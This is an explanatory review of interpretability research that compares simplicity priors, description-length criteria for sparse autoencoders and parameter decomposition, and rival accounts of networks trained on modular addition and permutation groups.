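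On the supernova data, the xˣ formulas dropped out of the top four, and the Friedmann equation, which was not among the 161 equations, rose to fourth. The new top formula was x·(2x + 1/x)/θ₀, an odd way of writing (2x² + 1)/θ₀ that probably arose because the library has no symbol for 1. The model also slightly favored division by a constant over multiplication by a constant, and Bartlett and colleagues say that a different set of equations could reverse that preference.

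They also compared selection rules on five known formulas with added noise. PySR's rule nearly always picked √x when it was the right formula. In many other cases the right formula was not on the Pareto front, so the rule could not pick it however much data there was. The plain description length did best overall. The learned prior did better on 213.81·(1 − e^(−0.547x)), which resembles many scientific laws, and worse on √x, probably because the 161 equations contain more powers than square roots.

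Desmond reports a search for the energy function that drove cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion just after the Big Bang. The search used only three measured quantities, so the prior and the library almost entirely determined which function won. With the k·ln(n) penalty, two different libraries gave the same winner, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which has a low penalty because it repeats one operator. With a prior trained on a catalogue of published inflation theories, the winner was θ₀·(θ₁ + log(φ)²) for a library with squares and cubes, and θ₀·φ^(θ₁/φ) for one with general powers.

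Researchers have not settled on either prior. *Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (2025) keeps k·ln(n) for simplicity, while *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing* (2026) uses the learned prior. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in symbolic regression, warns that a learned prior can keep a search away from reasonable formulas that do not resemble the equations it was trained on.

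That risk is greater for neural networks, since there is little reason to expect their algorithms to resemble the formulas in a physics textbook. A better prior would need a collection of algorithms that networks are known to use. Researchers could assemble one from earlier extractions, but each of those came from a search with its own operators and length penalty, and the new prior would reflect those choices.

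## Description-length criteria for features and parameters

A simplicity prior has the most influence when several explanations fit a network equally well, and even a tiny network can have thousands of them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then looked for explanations in two ways:

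- **Starting from the network.** A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections. Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside each possible circuit and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. A circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, or about 45,500 in all.
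- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each group by replacing its activations with those from another input, and required the output to change exactly as the algorithm predicted. This test accepted 159 placements, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit.

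Different circuits can implement the same algorithm, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Circuits extracted with common tokens had different connections from those extracted with rare ones, but the connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most groups shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Some of the 45,500 explanations of the XOR network may likewise describe one computation in several ways, but labelling a neuron as an OR gives a different algorithm from labelling it as an AND.

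When several explanations fit equally well, a natural way to choose between them is to take the shortest. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity (using few components) singled out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different candidate. Other researchers have developed the preference for short explanations by counting bits and by building a measure of length into the extraction method.

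### Counting the bits in a feature dictionary

At each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activations. Individual activations often have no clear meaning, so researchers rewrite the list using a feature dictionary, a large set of directions that each ideally stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a dictionary. Its encoder gives every feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them, and its decoder approximates the original list by summing the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength.

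Researchers usually train SAEs to use few active features. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits instead. They treat an SAE as a two-part code, in which a sender transmits the decoder once and then the active features for each token. The second part takes at most about

L₀ · (B + log₂ D) bits per token

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Naming one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits.

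For an SAE trained on GPT-2, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

The formula also shows why greater sparsity can make a description longer. An SAE with fewer active features usually needs a larger dictionary to stay equally accurate, and a larger dictionary makes each feature more expensive to name. Going from 65 active features to 60 saves bits only if the dictionary stays below about 87,000 features. At the extreme, every possible text of 128 tokens could have its own feature. Only one feature would then be active at a time, but naming it would take 1,999 bits, so the total would be 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which is what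 one gets by multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them.)

The formula leaves out the decoder, on the grounds that its description length is fixed and becomes negligible with enough data. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 dictionary, whose decoder takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, or 1.3 bits per token over 100 million tokens. It is not reasonable for a dictionary that grows with the data, because if the decoder isn't counted, the shortest explanation is a table of the recorded data. For example, if each of a million recorded activation lists had its own feature, the formula would give only 27 bits per token, far fewer than for the real SAE. Counting the decoder would add 5,376 bits per token, because it would have to contain every list.

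Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of various sizes with about the same reconstruction error and compared their description lengths. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Smaller dictionaries with more active features gave small fragments or patterns spread over the whole image, and larger, sparser ones gave nearly complete digits that resembled the training images. The strokes seem the most useful of these features, but the evidence is limited to one image dataset and a visual judgement of sampled features.

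Sparsity and length can also disagree about which features a dictionary should contain. Suppose that the activations contain two properties, A and B, each present a tenth of the time. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or it can have three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. Replacing general features with more specific ones like this is called feature splitting. Following Ayonrinde and colleagues' method of counting, the costs are:

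| A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average active features | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (by chance) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of the time (by chance) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 5% of the time | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 5% of the time | A alone, B alone, both | 0.15 | 0.859 |

The split dictionary is always sparser, but it takes fewer bits only when A and B occur together often enough.

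These figures assume a code that describes each feature separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues require this because people need to understand one feature without keeping track of all the others. A code that used the joint probabilities of the features would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, since both describe the same four cases.

Letting the code for one feature depend on another changes which dictionary gives the shortest description. Every bird is an animal, so a code can record whether something is an animal and then, only for animals, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than having one feature for birds and another for all other animals. But it makes two features active for each bird, so a sparsity penalty never favors it.

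### Splitting the weights into components

A feature dictionary describes what a layer produces, but not the weights that produce it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, decompose the weights themselves, with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They write the full set of weights, θ*, as a sum of components P₁, P₂ and so on, and train the components to meet three conditions:

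- **Faithfulness.** The components must add up to θ*. The loss is the mean squared difference between θ* and their sum.
- **Minimality.** The network should need few components for any one input. APD estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest effects, and trains their sum to give the same output as the full network.
- **Simplicity.** Each component that the network needs should be as simple as possible.

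They measure simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. For an input x, the ideal quantity to minimize is

Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where P_c,l is the part of component c in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on x and 0 otherwise. Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it gradually. Braun and colleagues therefore minimize a stand-in:

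Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p, with p between 0 and 1

Here the λs are the singular values of each matrix, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its directions. As p approaches 0, the term for each nonzero singular value approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank.

For larger p, the stand-in for rank also depends on the size of the weights. With p = 0.5, a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 4 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-two matrix with two singular values of 0.25 has a penalty of only 1. The penalty can therefore shrink components as well as simplify them. In one set of toy networks, the components that Braun and colleagues found pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were only 89% to 94% as long as the true ones. They suspect that the conflict between this penalty and the minimality loss caused the shrinkage.

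The smallest of these networks compresses five input features into two hidden dimensions. Its weight matrix has rank two, so standard factorizations such as singular value decomposition can split it into at most two components. APD found five, one per feature, although training was very brittle at this size. Another toy network computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. Some components also included part of a second function, and this happened more often when Braun and colleagues divided the neurons between two layers.

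### Random and adversarial removal

Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute. The next version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends SPD.

SPD trains a second network to estimate the importance g of every piece for every input, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). It then multiplies each piece by

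g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece stays at full strength, and an unnecessary one can have any strength from zero to full. The output should stay the same for every choice of r, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

This random scaling prevents the decomposition from being just a lookup table. In such a table, each recorded input would have its own component, which gave the right output for that input and was supposedly unnecessary for all the others. Only one component would be needed at a time, but the components would have no relation to the network's method. Leaving some of the supposedly unnecessary components partly in place would reveal this because they would interfere with the output, whereas deleting them all at once would leave the output correct.

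Random choices of r can still miss the worst cases. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training on random choices alone, an optimizer could find values of r that made the output worse than random. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also trains against values of r that an optimizer chooses to make the output as bad as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, which exclude the token embeddings, into 38,912 rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which the model used. It needed 205 of these per token on average. To judge accuracy, they measured the loss on new text (lower is better) and asked how much of the model's original training would have reached the same loss:

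| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition thus accounts for much of what the model does, but the 205 pieces alone perform like a model that stopped training early.

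Its resistance to adversarial choices of r is also limited. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. It was 0.83 after the adversary took 20 optimization steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so removing the wrong combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces can still ruin the output. They argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict. A network may pack many computations into the same neurons, and the ones not in use add a little noise that mostly cancels. An adversary could remove only the computations whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up. Bushnaq and colleagues have no satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough.

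The way pieces are counted also affects how VPD compares with other methods. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. One transcoder feature and one rank-one piece contain different numbers of weights, so Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods using three measures of sparsity. VPD had a lower loss at a given sparsity on all three. This advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on VPD's objective, but those transcoders did much worse when tested under conditions they had not been trained in.

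### Rank one as a primitive

VPD penalizes every rank-one piece equally, whatever it does, much as XOR counts as one symbol in a language that includes it, so one piece can hide several computations. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that packs 64 rank-one computations into layers of 21 neurons and uses one at a time. The computations form groups of eight that share either their source or their target neurons, and each group sums to a matrix that is also rank-one. The rank limit and the importance penalty together do not favor separating the computations in a group. They saw signs of the same problem in their trained decompositions, where some pieces did two unrelated things depending on whether the input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

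To discourage this, they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency with which the model needs a piece. One piece needed on half of the tokens therefore adds more to the penalty than two pieces that are each needed on a quarter. They justify this by description length: small errors in a frequently used piece affect more outputs, so the piece needs more bits to store. But they settled on the formula largely by trial and error.

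A real mechanism may also need several pieces from different layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that the model tends to need together. The grouping minimizes

Σ_i s_i · (log₂ k + α · r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often the model needs group i, and r_i is the group's total rank. The first term is the cost of naming a group from a shared list, and the second is the cost of writing out its weights. The constant α sets their relative importance, and it has a large effect. For two pieces that the model needs equally often, their formula for merging gives these thresholds when there are 10,000 groups: if α is 1, the two merge if each accompanies the other at least 13% of the time, but if α is 10, it takes 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and seldom used the groups, because most single pieces were already interpretable.

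### Which description should be short

SAEs give short descriptions of activations, and VPD gives short descriptions of the parameters that the network needs for an input. But researchers ultimately want to understand the computation, the series of nonlinear steps from input to output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short account of those steps. They say that they lack a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is, and that their penalties may not be the best choice.

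A network with two hidden neurons shows how much the choice can matter. It takes two bits, a and b, and computes their XOR exactly:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2·h₂

The hidden values (h₁, h₂) are (0, 0) if both bits are 0, (1, 0) if exactly one bit is 1, and (2, 1) if both are 1. We assume the four inputs are equally common.

A dictionary with two features can reproduce these values exactly in more than one way. It can have a feature (1, 0) for "exactly one" and a feature (2, 1) for "both". Or it can have a feature (1, 0) for "at least one" and a feature (1, 1) for "both", which add up to (2, 1) when both are active. The first-layer weights, which are all 1, can also split in several ways. They can stay together as a single rank-one piece that adds a and b, or they can form one piece per input or one per neuron. The table gives the best explanation by each measure,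 with averages over the four inputs:

| Quantity to minimize | Best explanation | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | "exactly one", "both" | 0.75 | "at least one", "both" | 1 |
| Bits for the features | "at least one", "both" | 1.62 | "exactly one", "both" | 1.81 |
| Rank of the first-layer weights needed | one piece that adds a and b | 0.75 | one piece per input or per neuron | 1 |
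| Operators, if XOR is available | a XOR b | 1 | (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) | 4 |

These explanations describe the same network differently. In the first row, the hidden layer computes the answer and the output layer only reads it off. In the second, the output layer subtracts an AND from an OR. In the third, the network counts the ones and applies two thresholds to the count. The last row describes only the network's behaviour. If the language lacks XOR, the alternative becomes the shortest.

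The second row also depends on the data. If each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, "exactly one" and "both" together take 0.76 bits, while "at least one" and "both" take 0.78, so the order reverses even though the network is the same.

The third row depends on the rule for deciding which weights the network needs. When both bits are 1, the correct output is 0, and deleting all the first-layer weights also gives 0, so a test based on full deletion counts them as unnecessary. Halving them gives an output of 1, so a test that allows partial removal, as in SPD and VPD, counts them as necessary.

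Each measure also leaves some operations unpenalized. The rank of the weights does not include the −1 in h₂, although the network needs it to tell one 1 from two. Braun and colleagues treat such constants, called biases, as a separate component that is always active. The ReLUs are also unpenalized, just as any function of a single position's values counts as one operation in RASP. The sparsity measure penalizes a feature for a combination, such as "both", no more than a feature for a single bit. Choosing what to penalize therefore helps determine which computations count as simple, as choosing primitives does.

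### Networks that do not use their shortest description

Choosing the shortest explanation that fits a network assumes that the network is likely to use a short one. Training does not guarantee this, because it adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors, regardless of how long a readable description would be. For example, Michaud and colleagues' RNN for bitwise AND kept a distinction in its hidden states that its output did not need, and the shortest program for its behaviour leaves that distinction out.

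Redundancy causes a similar problem. Makou and colleagues note that a model can often do without any one of several connections because the computation has other routes. A method that searches for a small circuit keeps one route and drops the others, and small differences in the input tokens can change which one it keeps. VPD's removal test would not restore the missing routes, because if either of two pieces is enough on its own, marking only one as essential passes the test. The description then omits the other piece even though the network runs both.

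Parameter decomposition partly answers the objection. Its pieces add up to the network's actual weights, and any selection of them is a network with the original architecture. A transcoder, by contrast, can learn a computation that the original layer could not perform. Bushnaq and colleagues describe parameter decomposition's constraint as letting the network determine the form of its own description. The constraint rules out many explanations, including any that match only the outputs. But the first-layer weights of the small XOR network can be split exactly by input, split exactly by neuron, or left whole, and only the rank penalty determines which is chosen.

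Another defence of preferring short explanations is that length measures how hard an explanation is to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as one reason for the cost function they use to group pieces. A short description that leaves out backup routes can still predict the network's behaviour in nearly every case. Méloux and colleagues likewise say that several conflicting explanations may be acceptable when the aim is prediction or control. This is a good reason to want a short explanation, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that shorter explanations are more likely to be true.

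If a network had a single shortest decomposition and training found it, repeated runs should agree. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times with different random seeds and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.48 for the directions the pieces write to and 0.52 for those they read from. The average was 0.13 before training, so the runs find some common structure. Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed better, with averages of 0.81 and 0.61 for the two types tested. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions, although runs could also differ because training stopped short of the best one.

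## Rival explanations of networks that learned group operations

Different researchers, using different parts of mathematics, have given conflicting explanations of networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The thousands of conflicting labellings of the small XOR network, by contrast, came from one team using one set of concepts.

### Groups, cosets and representations

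A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and (a·b)·c must equal a·(b·c). The hours on a clock form a group under addition modulo 12, where 9 + 5 = 2. The group S5 consists of the 120 permutations of the numbers 1 to 5. Its operation performs one permutation after another, with xy meaning "first y, then x". If y sends 5 to 3 and x sends 3 to 1, then xy sends 5 to 1. Unlike in addition, the order matters, so xy and yx can be different permutations.

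A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave 5 in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group gives a coset, and the cosets divide the group into blocks of equal size. In addition modulo 6, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The subgroup of 24 permutations has five cosets, which sort S5 by where a permutation sends 5. Putting the fixed element on the other side gives a different set of five cosets, which sort S5 by which number a permutation sends to 5.

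A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For the clock, hour a can be represented by a rotation of 30·a degrees. For S5, each permutation can be represented by a 5-by-5 matrix of zeros and ones that shuffles the entries of a vector. All of these matrices leave (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it contains no smaller nonzero subspace that is closed under all the matrices. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of them is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

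The squares of the seven representations' dimensions add up to 120, and weighted sums of the matrix entries can produce any function on the 120 permutations. Representations can therefore describe any weights, so describing a network with them is informative only if a few are enough.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and explained it with trigonometry. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, summarise the algorithm in three steps:

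1. Look up the cosine and sine of ωa and ωb, where ω = 2πk/113 for a whole number k, called a frequency.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of ω(a + b).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

The score is highest when c = a + b. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores only 0.0015 lower, but a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

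The second step can work in at least two ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes two algorithms proposed by Zhong and colleagues (2023). Both start by placing a and b on a circle. The "clock" adds their angles, which requires multiplying cosines and sines. The "pizza" takes their midpoint, which requires only addition.

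On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and twice 4 is 8, the correct sum. The midpoint of 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, and twice 10 is 20, which is also 8 on the dial. Later layers therefore have to treat opposite directions, such as 4 and 10, alike. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, which gives no direction. In general, the strength of the signal is proportional to |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so a pizza network needs other frequencies for the pairs on which one frequency fails.

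Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test for pizza networks, in which the score of the right answer should depend on a − b. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes their measure, which is near 1 if a − b makes no difference to that score. It was 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, and they classed anything below 0.6 as a pizza network.

McCracken and colleagues tried to cover both algorithms with one description based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two have no common factor. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

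The theorem cannot apply directly to a prime modulus such as 67, where no such cosets exist, so McCracken and colleagues defined approximate cosets. A neuron with frequency 11 gives nearly the same value to a and a + 6, because 11 × 6 is 66, one less than 67. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on therefore form a chain in which neighbours get nearly the same value, and a stretch of that chain is an approximate coset. In their account, the network uses several random frequencies, and the answer lies where the approximate cosets overlap. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies are enough for modulus 59 to give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large needs about two more.

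The evidence that neurons in these networks compute waves is good. In multilayer networks without attention, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron's input with a fitted sum of sines and keep 100% accuracy. But their theorem about approximate cosets assumes such waves, and the inputs on which a wave is positive always form a stretch of the chain, so evidence for waves supports the trigonometric account equally well. They had first expected a theorem about exact cosets, found that networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, and then widened the concept of a coset to fit the other frequencies. They also say that pizza and clock circuits can carry out their algorithm in very different ways, and their description unifies the two mainly by leaving out the step on which they differ.

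Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network do not differ at that step. They examined the example networks that Zhong and colleagues published, grouping neurons by frequency and finding the directions in which each group varies most. In both the clock and the pizza network, two directions explained over 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed the disc of midpoints that defines the pizza. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found that those with learned attention (supposedly clocks) were almost indistinguishable from those with uniform attention (supposedly pizzas). In contrast, a network that received a and b through separate weights kept the two angles apart, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring.

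They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. Several of them also wrote the paper on approximate cosets, so this conclusion is not an independent check of that work. It does not account for the scores of 0.85 and 0.17, which measure outputs, not the shape of the first layer. But a high score may not identify a clock, because a torus would probably score as highly. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990, but they have separate weights for a and b.

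All of these descriptions assume that a neuron works with one frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this pattern in a network with 1,024 neurons, and McCracken and colleagues found that extra frequencies become rarer as networks get wider. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single-neuron network need not settle on one frequency, so the pattern doesn't follow from the task alone.

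### Composition by representations

The dispute over S5 is easier to compare, because the researchers used the same task and the same type of network. The network receives two permutations x and y and must name xy. It has one hidden layer, and the score it gives to each possible answer z is

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ_i u_i(z) · ReLU(l_i(x) + r_i(y))

Each neuron i therefore has three lists of 120 numbers, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. An explanation has to describe what is in these lists and why the right answer gets the highest score.

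Chughtai and colleagues generalised the trigonometric algorithm to other groups by replacing its rotations, which are representations of modular addition, with representations of those groups. For a representation ρ, their algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy·z⁻¹). The correct z makes this matrix the identity, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2·cos(ω(a + b − c)), the same score as in the trigonometric algorithm.

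They projected the network's weights, hidden activations and scores onto the space that belongs to each representation. Two of the seven representations, the sign and the standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only that part lowered the loss by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, 1 for the sign representation and 4² for the standard. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard representation's ρ(xy) raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

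The weak point of Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is that it does not show how ReLU neurons, which add their inputs and set negative sums to zero, multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. Only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons matched ρ(xy), while 76.7% matched ρ(x) or ρ(y) separately and 12.1% matched none of them. They suggest that the unmatched part is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU.

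Their measurements could show which representation a neuron used, but not which of the many functions in that representation's space it computed. For example, a neuron passes their projection test perfectly if its input weight depends only on where y sends 5 and the weight's five possible values add up to zero. A neuron whose input weight is the trace of ρ(y) also passes perfectly, although its weight, unlike the first neuron's, is not constant on cosets.

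### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and looked at the values of single neurons before the ReLU. Many neurons took only a few distinct values, and each value corresponded to one coset of a subgroup.

They describe an example neuron that tests whether xy sends 5 to 1. It assigns the values v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) to the numbers 1 to 5. If x sends k to 1 and y sends 5 to j, the left input is v_k and the right input is −v_j. Their sum is zero exactly when k = j, meaning that xy sends 5 to 1. When the sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the relative score of every answer that sends 5 to 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. The network has such tests for all 25 combinations of start and destination, and it finds xy by eliminating the answers that fail.

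To check how common this pattern was, Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of a subgroup, relative to its total variance. They tried the subgroups of S5 (156) and S6 (1,455) and kept the best match for each neuron. Over 99.2% of neurons in 228 networks varied less within cosets than overall, most of them by a factor of more than a million. Removing the neurons that failed the test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S5.

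They also argue that cosets explain the evidence for matrix multiplication. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. So the trace of ρ(xy·z⁻¹) is one less than the number of items that xy and z send to the same place, and 25 coset tests would count those items. The two accounts predict the same pattern of scores, so measuring the scores more accurately could not distinguish them.

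The hidden layer provides better evidence. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons that shared only the type of subgroup, such as "leaves 1 in place" and "leaves 2 in place", although such neurons often belong to the same representation. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where it means multiplying 1s and −1s.

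Their own account also has gaps. Many sets of values give zero whenever xy lies in the right coset, and the account does not determine which set each neuron uses. The choice matters because a wrong answer's score drops only if some neuron that tests for it fires. The account also leaves out the bias, which is large in practice.

### ρ-sets

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two vocabularies. Its main concept is the ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute among themselves. For the standard representation of S5, five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions form a ρ-set. From the weights of a network that learned to compose permutations of four items, Wu and colleagues extracted the corners of a tetrahedron.

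In their account, one group of neurons computes

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

where the sum covers every pair of vectors b and b′ in the ρ-set, and a is one fixed vector that all of these neurons share.

With the vector a set to Stander and colleagues' five values, v, the formula gives 25 neurons. Neuron (i, j) tests whether xy sends j to i. It computes v_k − v_m, where x sends k to i and y sends j to m, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output weight is −4/5 for the answers that send j to i and +1/5 for all others. The total activity of the 25 neurons is 40 for every x and y, because each ordered pair of the five values occurs in exactly one neuron. Every answer therefore gets 40/5 = 8 points, minus the activity of the five neurons that test for it.

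For the right answer, all five of these neurons output zero, so it scores 8. A wrong answer pairs at least one value with a smaller one, which lowers its score by at least 2, so it scores at most 6. The lead of 2 is the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. If each neuron had its own list of values, the five neurons testing for a wrong answer might all output zero on some inputs, and that answer would tie with the right one. Neither earlier team had described the shared vector a.

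Wu and colleagues prove that a single input list has the form bᵀρ(x)a, with b in a suitable ρ-set, exactly when it uses one representation and is constant on cosets. Each earlier team had therefore found a true property of single neurons, and Wu and colleagues mostly add an explanation of how neurons fit together. All three accounts agree that the networks use few representations, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, still describes trained networks this way.

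Wu and colleagues also use ρ-sets to explain why networks favour some representations over others. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations of low dimension. Over 50 training runs, however, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one, the standard multiplied by the sign. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. The order in which networks favoured the representations matched the size of the smallest ρ-set, not the dimension.

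### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by changing their networks in several ways and checking that the effects were as they expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and {0}, so those networks cannot be using cosets. The table gives the average loss over 128 runs for each group:

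| Change | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000197 | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right input weights | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 0.00000197 | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 0.0021 | 0.780 |

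Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, so the losses start higher, but every change has the same kind of effect in both columns. Stander and colleagues had considered the improvement from the absolute value especially strong evidence because matrix multiplication does not predict it, but the formula with ρ-sets also predicts it. ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and the s/2 terms cancel when the neurons are summed. Using |s| instead doubles all the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that already answers correctly. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it because a different algorithm passes too.

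### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, which they first applied to small networks that find the largest of four numbers. The researcher turns the explanation into a program, called a verifier, that reads the network's weights and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The verifier must be sound, meaning that the bound can never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. The quality of the explanation then depends on how close the bound comes to the true accuracy and how long the verifier takes to run.

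Two verifiers can be written without an explanation of the network. One always returns 0, which is a sound but useless (vacuous) lower bound on accuracy. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation should allow a verifier that is much faster than trying every input and still returns a high bound.

Wu and colleagues' verifier for ρ-sets works in four steps:

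1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, after checking that the claimed ρ-sets and the shared vector a have the required properties.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong one in the idealised network.
3. Calculate, from the differences in weights, the most by which the real network could reduce that lead on each input.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

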